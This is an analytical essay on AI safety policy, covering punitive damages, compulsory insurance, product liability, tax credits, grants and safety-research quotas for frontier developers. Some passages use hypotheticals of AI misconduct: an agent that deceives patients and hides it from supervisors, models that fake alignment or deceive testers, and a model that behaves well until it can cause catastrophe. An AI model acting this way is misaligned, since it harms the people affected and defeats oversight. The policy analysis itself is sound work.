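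If an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $500 million a year. If the developer can pay only $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because it removes the need to prove negligence but doesn't increase the amount the developer can pay.

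Weil proposes making the company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would let each patient collect $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that the company pays for the full $2 billion of expected harm.

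Weil makes this proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He was still arguing for it in early 2026, according to the notice of a talk at Harvard (2026).

Existing law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil believes state courts could change the common-law rules but that legislation is more likely. A statute would still be subject to the constitutional limit.

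The jury would also have to estimate the risk. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He is right that regulators also have to guess, but a regulator makes one guess for the whole industry, while two juries could reach figures ten times apart for similar accidents. Insurers are reluctant to cover liabilities that unpredictable.

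A more serious problem is that the accident may never happen. The $2 billion award covers the risk only if every release of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to rise to $20 billion to compensate. At one in a hundred, it would have to be $200 billion, which most developers couldn't pay. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly when warning shots are rare. They would be rare with a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do enormous damage.

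Companies might also prevent the smaller harms without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the drug-trial example, the developer could add a filter that checks how patients were recruited but leave the system just as likely to deceive its supervisors about other things. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This condition is sensible, but it requires the jury to answer another difficult technical question.

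Liability can't address some dangers. If one developer publishes a model, a rival learns from it, and a third company rushes out an unsafe product to stay ahead, no court would make the first developer pay for the third company's accident. Weil would use other measures for such race effects, including antitrust exemptions and international agreements.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. An overconfident founder would have to persuade a cautious insurer, or investors willing to put up the money, before training or releasing a model. This partly solves the problem of rare warning shots, because the developer starts paying before anything goes wrong. But it works only if the insurer stands to lose money, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint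 California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned the state's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more, setting conditions and refusing some claims. In Trout's model, published in December 2025, insurance makes the world safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. This can happen only where companies were taking too little care, since an insurer can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount.

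Trout sees plenty of room for improvement in frontier AI. He points to the race for market share, the overconfidence of young companies and the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful mistake becomes more likely as more developers make their own decisions. For example, if ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. An insurer they share could give them a second opinion. He sees much less need for compulsory insurance against everyday product failures, because customers already punish the company and insurers have begun selling cover.

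His most original argument is that an insurer could pay for the costly, easily copied safety research that developers neglect. Suppose a $40 million study would cut expected losses by $10 million a year at each of eight developers. In the first year, a developer that paid for the study alone would recover a quarter of the cost, while an insurer covering all eight would save $80 million. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Compulsory insurance helps here too, because the insurer needn't fear that developers will cancel once its research has made them safer.

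Trout expects an insurer to pay for work on testing for dangerous capabilities and controlling untrustworthy agents, but not on entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' products. These new methods may matter most if, as some researchers believe, current ones can't be made safe enough.

The design of the mandate matters a great deal. Trout rejects one that makes many companies buy $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims to teach them about the risk. He recommends the following instead:

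- Only the few developers at the frontier must buy cover, and only for named catastrophic risks.
- The policy pays at least $2 billion and can't exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure, as ordinary policies do.
- The insurer has a strong financial rating and isn't the developer's own subsidiary. Otherwise Google and Microsoft would simply insure themselves.

He expects the commercial market to fail to provide cover much above $500 million per company. He therefore proposes that legislators encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force existing insurers into a shared pool if the developers don't. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, can borrow their engineers, and gives each member a reason to watch the others.

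Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies finding that insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. American nuclear operators formed their mutual insurer only after the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened even though they already had cover from an insurer that inspected plants. Insurers have also handled unforeseen dangers badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened.

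The size of the policy is also a weakness. With the 1-in-1,000 chance of $500 billion in harm, a $2 billion policy covers 0.4% of the damage, and the insurer's expected payout is $2 million a year. Even a premium many times higher would reflect little of the full danger. The benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, conditions and research, which makes Trout's mutual look more like a private regulator than a way of pricing risk.

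Trout and Weil disagree about whether to cap AI developers' liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear operators and made them insure up to the cap. Trout thinks a high cap would lower premiums with little loss of safety, because spending on precautions stops rising beyond some level of damages. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A high cap matters mainly for the richest developers, since a company with $50 billion can't pay more than that anyway. Weil has the better argument for the richest developers, whose owners could lose far more.

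The insurance market isn't ready to cover the risks of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk sits in general policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun writing exclusions. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. The report, whose contributors include people at insurers and AI developers, suggests that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards. For the most extreme risks, it proposes a developers' mutual, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. A legislature that wanted to make catastrophe cover compulsory now would first have to help create an insurer to provide it.

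### Rewriting product liability

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability. It would settle the dispute over whether software is a product, which would most help people harmed by chatbots. It would change little for a catastrophe, because a company with $50 billion still couldn't pay $500 billion in damages.

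The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

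The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A family suing over an AI medical adviser might therefore not need to explain how a neural network reached its answer.

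Companies can avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring published research on a danger. But it has less reason to investigate a danger that nobody understands yet, because its own discovery could remove the defence. Strict liability without this defence would give developers more reason to do that research.

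### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour, and keep their documentation up to date. They could still be sued for reckless or wilful misconduct.

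Suppose a system for reading scans misses 2% of tumours and its developer publishes this figure. A doctor relies on the system and misses a patient's cancer. Under the bill, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows the error rate can decide when to order a second reading. But if the developer could cut the error rate to 1% by spending $5 million, the bill would remove much of the developer's legal incentive to spend it.

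Granting immunity for disclosure makes most sense when the user can act on what the developer discloses. A doctor often can, but the patient in the hospital break-in could not, and publishing the agent's faults would not have protected her. A legislature that wants to reward good practice can offer something weaker than immunity. In most American cases, compliance with a safety rule is already evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof of it. The early version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut.

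Immunity for meeting a demanding safety standard would be easier to defend than immunity for publishing documents. Even then, the standard would have to improve quickly, because a developer that stays immune by passing last year's tests has no legal reason to invent better ones.

### What the lawsuits have produced so far

The most important American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a Florida judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

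The ruling gave other claimants a way to argue that a chatbot is a product, but because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot was defective, and other developers were left without a standard to follow. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to this, though regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

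In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about such errors and worked to reduce them, and Walters hadn't shown what more a careful company would have done. Negligence is difficult to prove in practice because plaintiffs have to show this. Walters also couldn't show any damage, because the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

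Companies that use someone else's chatbot can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The compensation, about C$650, is too small to change an airline's behaviour on its own, but the ruling may lead companies to check their chatbots' answers.

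Each of these cases involves one identifiable victim and a conversation that could serve as evidence in court. They show that tort law can handle this kind of harm, though slowly. We can infer very little from them about how it would handle an accident with thousands of victims and several companies to blame.

### When companies stop writing things down

A company can reduce its liability by causing less harm or by making the harm harder to prove. Trout considers the second the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, because the insurer saves money either way. He points to cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes helped customers with legal manoeuvres instead of better security.

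Suppose a developer's researcher finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 3% of conversations with distressed teenagers. If she writes this down and the company releases the chatbot anyway, her report could help a family prove negligence and perhaps recklessness, which can lead to punitive damages. The family would have less evidence if the company had never run the test. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but ordinary tort law seldom requires it to create evidence. The EU's presumption has the same gap, because a company can disclose only evidence that it already has.

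Strict liability weakens a developer's temptation to avoid testing for dangers. If the company must pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, avoiding the test saves it little, and finding the problem early can save it a great deal. Weil's punitive damages could bring the temptation back, because a developer's own risk estimate could be used against it. In his drug-trial case, an internal memo putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be the best evidence for a $2 billion award. A statute adopting his scheme should therefore let the jury assume a high risk when a developer has no serious estimate.

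Legislatures can also protect some findings from use in court. US federal courts don't let claimants use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals report errors to patient-safety organisations without having to give claimants the reports, although the patient's medical records remain available. A rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a failure that it promptly reports to a safety body, but leave the conversation logs and test results available to the victim. It shouldn't protect a company that found a danger and released the model without fixing it.

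## Paying for safety research

Rivals can copy much safety research without paying for it, so even a well-run developer turns down projects that would cost it more than they would save it, however much they would help other developers. Projects that would pay for themselves at a single company can also be delayed. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models would cost $12 million to develop and save each of six developers $15 million. Any of them could profit from paying for it, but each would profit more by waiting for another to pay, so the work could start years late.

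A company that develops a safety method can protect its investment by keeping the method secret, but then its rivals' models stay dangerous. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, suggests that the company could patent the method and license it to everyone at a modest royalty. This would work poorly for much AI research, because American courts often reject patents on software methods as abstract ideas, and a company can't easily tell whether a rival used its method to train a model.

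A company can sometimes benefit from sharing its safety research. Volvo effectively gave its three-point seat belt to other carmakers in 1959 and became famous for safety. But Ford had offered seat belts for $9 extra three years earlier and gained no advantage, and an AI developer can't know beforehand which result its own safety work will bring.

A legislature can instead use public money to pay for the research, in four main ways.

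| Method | Who picks the topic | Who bears the risk of failure | When the state pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants and public institutes | A public body, often choosing among researchers' proposals | The public | Before or during the work |
| Public computing | Researchers, if the operator approves | The public for the chips, researchers for their time | Mostly before the work |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | The state sets the goal, and entrants choose the method | The entrants | After someone succeeds |
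| Tax credit | The company | Mostly the company, which pays the rest of the cost | After the company has spent the money |

### Grants and public institutes

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The project started with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million each, and some also receive computing time. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

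Grants suit research that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. If a fund backs 20 projects at £1 million each, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. A public fund can accept those odds if a breakthrough would be worth £100 million to society, but a company that could capture only £5 million of that value would not. A joint fund also eases the free-rider problem among developers, although any of them can still decline to contribute and let the others pay.

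The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a public institute in the United States, tests models with their developers' agreement. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have given the Center $300 million over three years. Later that month the House Science Committee approved a separate bill for the Center, H.R. 9363. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that this bill would provide $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment and left the sum to be decided later.

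All these figures are authorisations, which set how much Congress may provide. Congress must appropriate the money separately, and for 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for the Center. A bill that authorises $100 million a year can still leave the Center with $10 million.

The bill's dates also need correcting. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted with some changes, funds the Center through fiscal year 2032 but closes it five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the Center would close less than three months into its last funded year. The same text lets the Center hire 15 specialists outside the normal civil-service rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove this limit, then withdrew it.

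Public funds are tiny compared with private investment. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* puts venture capital investment in US AI companies at about $194 billion in 2025. At that rate, investors put in $20 million every 54 minutes. The Center can still be useful at this size by studying problems that no company would pay to solve, such as how to compare the dangers of different companies' models.

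Extra money also buys less research when few people can do the work. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, and that estimates ignoring this could overstate the spending's effect by 30% to 50%. Safety research probably has the same problem, since developers compete for the same researchers. A legislature should therefore pay to train people as well. The Workforce for AI Trust Act, which the House Science Committee approved 35 to 0 at the same meeting, would support fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern AI systems.

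### Public computing

Academic researchers often lack the chips to experiment on large models. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, gives them computing power, data, software and training. The CREATE AI Act, which the committee approved by 29 votes to 0, would make the resource permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, told the committee that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

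California has a similar plan for a public cluster of AI chips, called CalCompute. SB 53, the state's disclosure law, provides for a consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed at the University of California. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must estimate the cost of building and running it. But this part of SB 53 takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it, and the act itself appropriated none. Buying the chips would take a further spending decision, even after the report is complete.

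At $2 an hour per chip, $20 million rents about 1,100 advanced chips for a year. That would be plenty for a university to retrain and examine smaller models whose weights are public, but not to build a frontier model, because a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations costs about seven times as much. Computing time also doesn't give researchers access to a company's unpublished models, and some dangers may appear only in those.

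Neither programme is only for safety research. A university could use its computing time to make a model better at chess or at finding new materials. If safety projects received 10% of the computing time, a legislature that spent $100 million on chips would be buying $10 million of computing for safety. The legislature can reserve time for safety research in the statute, but it then has to define safety research, as it would for a tax credit.

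### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize works best when the state can recognise a solution but doesn't know who will find it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The winning team received $4 million in August 2025. DARPA could score the entrants objectively because it had planted flaws in the test software.

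A prize has to be large enough to cover the risk that entrants take. If a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize must be $40 million for it to break even on average. A small company might still be unable to afford the work before it is paid, which is why DARPA gave seven of them $1 million each in advance. Several teams may also spend money on the same idea, which is wasteful if the idea is obvious but useful if nobody knows which approach will work.

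In a purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a product instead of offering a lump sum. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if regulators authorised it and the company delivered. Arbel proposes using government purchasing in a similar way for AI. Companies that lead on safety would get priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.

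He also proposes a tax credit for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate. For example, a business that spent $1 million on a certified service might get $100,000 back. The credit would affect foreign developers too, because without a certificate their services would effectively cost American customers more. But if customers spent $50 billion a year on certified services, a 10% credit would cost the government $5 billion a year, and most of it might go to customers who would have bought those services anyway.

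Both schemes need a test of which models are safe, but AI has no safety test as reliable as a vaccine trial. Arbel wants the certificate to cover, among other things, resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Nobody can yet test for that with confidence. A legislature could start with narrower goals that a judge can score, such as detecting hidden instructions that researchers have planted in a model. It should also require winners to publish their methods so that others can use the research it paid for.

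Arbel thinks honours could work as well as money. He cites an estimate that the Baldrige award, an American prize for quality management that carries no cash, produced benefits 820 times its cost. He also points to a workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence because workplaces generally need a below-average injury rate to join. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), a study of a century of English agricultural contests, offers better support. It found that prizes attracted many more entrants, and that medals mattered more than money.

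### What a tax credit buys

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and the state introduces a 20% credit. If the developer spends 1% more for each 1% fall in price, its spending rises to $120 million. The state pays 20% of that, or $24 million, and gets $20 million of new research, or 83 cents' worth per public dollar. Most of the credit goes to research the developer was already doing.

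If the developer also relabels $50 million of ordinary product work as safety research, it claims the credit on $170 million. The state then pays $34 million for the same $20 million of new research, or 59 cents of new research per dollar of credit.

The one-for-one response is close to what economists have measured for research in general, but only in the long run. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, studied nine countries and found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised spending by about 1% at first and by just under 10% eventually. At the initial rate, the developer in the example would add only $2 million of research, and the state would get 10 cents of extra research for each dollar it spent. The delay matters because the industry releases new models every few months. Studies of smaller companies have found much stronger responses, probably because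 those companies are short of cash, so the results are a poor guide to how frontier developers would respond.

Frontier developers may respond less than the average company. In Tsoy's model, with β at 1, a firm that does all its own safety training would increase it by only about 12% if the price fell by 20%. A shortage of chips would weaken the credit further. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, but the developer could earn $5 by using that hour to make its models more capable. The credit would then take 40 cents off a real cost of $5, or 8%. If research also rose by 8%, the state would get about 37 cents of new research per dollar of credit.

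Arbel argues that even a rich developer would respond, because the credit changes how it divides its money and chips. He notes that OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and later left the team with 1% or 2%. His precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases, and hundreds of new drugs followed. But the act also gave each approved drug seven years of protection from competitors, so the new drugs can't be attributed to the credit alone.

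The state can get far more for its money by paying only for increases in spending.

| Design of the 20% credit | Cost to the state | New research | New research per public dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All safety research | $24 million | $20 million | $0.83 |
| All safety research, with $50 million relabelled | $34 million | $20 million | $0.59 |
| Only spending above $100 million | $4 million | $20 million | $5.00 |
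| Only spending above $100 million, with $50 million relabelled | $14 million | $20 million | $1.43 |

A tax credit for increased spending on safety research needs a fixed baseline to work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% credit for companies that spend more on safety research than they did the year before. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra dollar spent this year earns the company 25 cents but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. The company gains only by getting the money a year earlier, which is worth about 2 cents at an interest rate of 10%, so the credit barely lowers the cost of research. Congress dropped a moving baseline from the general research credit in 1989.

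The memo doesn't make clear whether the credit covers only the increase in a qualifying company's research spending or all of it. If it covers all of it, a company that raises its research spending from $100 million to $101 million receives $25.25 million for $1 million of new work. The drafter should fix the baseline at, for example, average spending over the three years before the bill's introduction, adjusted for inflation. The credit should also be refundable, meaning that the state pays it even to a company that owes no tax. Otherwise it gives a loss-making developer little immediate reason to do more research.

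The main advantage of a tax credit over a grant is that it can pay for work on a company's unpublished models, which university researchers seldom see. The company also contributes most of the money, so it has a reason to drop projects that aren't working. But the company will choose the topics that help it most, and the findings may not help anyone else unless it has to publish them.

### What counts as safety research

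The Orphan Drug Act covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, a line that officials can check by counting patients. Safety research has no such line. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas:

- governance
- security against attacks
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency
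- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI

A company could argue that redesigning a chat window is research on collaboration, or that training a model on people's ratings is alignment research, even though it would do that training anyway.

Much good safety work also makes models more capable. An agent that makes fewer mistakes over a long task is less likely to delete a customer's files, but it is also easier to sell and more useful to a criminal. This overlap makes safety claims hard to check, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety.

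One way to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable is to compare models of equal capability. Suppose an ordinary model deceives its testers in 10% of trials, while a model trained with a new method scores the same on general tests of coding and reasoning but deceives its testers in only 2%. There is a good case for counting the new method as safety research. If the new model deceives testers less often than a weaker model does, but no less often than an equally capable one, the company has only built a more capable model.

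A subsidy shouldn't exclude every project that improves a company's product, since that would rule out some of the most useful work. It matters more whether the company would have done the project anyway, in which case the state wastes its money, and whether the project makes models more dangerous overall. Funding a project that makes models slightly safer but much more capable could make a disaster more likely.

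Arbel expects little abuse. He argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into it. This argument doesn't address relabelling, where a company carries on with its ordinary work and only changes how it describes that work on its tax return. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24% of the research that companies reported. Arbel does accept that mislabelling is a serious concern, and would have outsiders attest to and audit the claims.

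A drafter can limit relabelling in several ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to publish their findings, apart from sensitive details, which would screen out some capability work because companies don't want to reveal their best methods to rivals. The law could also cover only a short list of topics and require a technical agency to approve large projects before they start. The group's proposal would instead leave administration to the Treasury and the tax service, which could consult technical agencies but wouldn't have to. Payments to outside researchers are the easiest spending to verify, because they leave a contract and an invoice. Grants avoid much of the problem, since reviewers can judge each proposal without defining the whole field.

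### Whether rewards are easier to pass

Arbel calls tax credits, purchasing preferences and public honours "catalytic regulation". He argued in April 2026 that they could pass where restrictions couldn't, because Washington saw AI as a race with China and the industry was fighting even light rules. Rewards don't slow developers or force them to comply with anything. They could also prepare the way for stricter law by helping regulators learn what to require. If subsidised research produces a better method and several companies adopt it, a court or regulator can later treat its use as reasonable care.

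The committee votes of June 2026 support the political part of this argument, but only to a limited extent, because similar bills have come this far before. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endorsed an earlier bill to establish the Center, which passed the committee in September 2024. The CREATE AI Act passed the committee on the same day and, as Axios (2024) reported, was ready for a vote in both chambers. Neither became law. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) describes a campaign to put the 25% safety credit into the big tax and spending bill of 2025. The final act left out the credit but let companies deduct the full cost of their domestic research immediately, whether it was for safety or capability.

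None of the bills from the June package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins, and gives the Center's funding as $100 million a year for three years. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding duties, so duties have so far done better in the states than rewards have in Congress. Rewards may meet less opposition, but they have fewer advocates and need money every year.

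Public opinion has also moved since Arbel wrote. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A president who opposes restrictions can still veto them, so rewards may remain the easier federal measure for now, though this is a weaker claim than the one Arbel made in April.

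The main objection to relying on rewards is that they leave unsafe releases legal. A developer could collect $24 million for safety research, learn from it that a new model helps people make biological weapons, and release the model anyway. H.R. 9363 has the same gap because it gives the Center no power to regulate or enforce. Arbel concedes that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, but argues they "foreclose nothing".

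H.R. 9363 offers developers help instead of orders, but it would also forbid federal, state and local governments to use information that a company gives the Center to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer handed over test results showing that its model could help design a virus, California couldn't use those results to regulate the model. The clause encourages companies to share what they know, which is useful while testing is voluntary. But it could stop officials from using the best evidence of danger, so a drafter should at least exempt information about imminent threats to life.

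*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. A tax credit would then work partly like a small fine. A developer that expects to earn $2 billion from a model won't hold it back to keep a $24 million credit, so a legislature that wants to stop the release has to forbid it.

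## Requiring safety research and protecting outside researchers

A legislature can increase safety research without funding it. It can require developers to do the research, and it can protect outsiders who want to test models but fear losing their accounts or being sued.

### A fixed share of the budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and argued that making models larger would not solve problems such as false but convincing answers. The proposal was an appeal, not a draft law, so it didn't have to define what spending would count.

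Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. Research takes 55% of the total, so a law that reserved a third of research computing power for safety would raise safety's share of the total to about 18%. If all of the increase came from capability research, that research's share would fall to about 37%. With Gan's baseline numbers, the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power, so capability research would be about 14% slower.

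The developer could instead leave capability research alone and take the computing power from customers, whose share would fall from 45% to 25%. A company in a race would probably prefer this, so the quota might not slow the race at all. Gan compares how much customers lose under each option for the same reduction in risk. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level Gan finds that customers lose less if capability research is slowed. A law meant to slow capability research has to cap it as well as set a minimum for safety research.

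### Meeting the number without doing the work

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $9 billion and must spend $3 billion of it on safety. It could report the following:

- $1 billion for monitoring its own models. OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), so watching $5 billion of computing would cost this much.
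- $1.2 billion for its routine training on people's ratings.
- $500 million for protecting its data centres from thieves.
- $300 million from charging its safety team $5 an hour for chips that cost $2.

Most of this spending is useful, but none of it pays for a new experiment. The company could also shrink the budget that the quota is based on. If it reclassified $3 billion of capability research as product engineering, its quota would fall to $2 billion.

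Counting chip-hours instead of dollars would stop the overcharging. Gan notes that outsiders can measure computing power, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", so an inspector can't just count the chips in a safety laboratory. A company could also easily waste chip-hours by running the same test a million times overnight, while a researcher with a good new idea may need very few chip-hours.

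The law also has to define the total to which the percentage applies. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give safety 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. If its total later grew tenfold, keeping that promise would take only 2% of the new total. A quota should therefore apply to the computing power a developer actually uses each year.

A minimum can also become a target. Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they haven't. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) found in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* that companies below 2% raised their spending, but large companies above it cut theirs.

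A safety research quota that covers only the company's own research mostly produces paperwork. A quota would be harder to evade if the developer had to pay part of it to outside laboratories chosen by a public body. But that is very close to a tax that funds grants, and a legislature willing to pass it should probably call it a tax.

### Requiring a result

If a law requires developers to achieve a result, regulators don't need to count developers' spending. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to write a safety case, a structured argument that the platform is safe, and get the regulator to accept it before they could operate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier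 AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about developing an AI system as well as deploying it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four arguments. A developer could argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. The argument from incapability is the easiest to support with today's tests, but it fails once a model can do the dangerous task. The developer then has to show that its controls work or that the model is trustworthy, which may require methods that nobody has invented. The duty therefore requires more research as models become more dangerous, without anyone having to revise a percentage.

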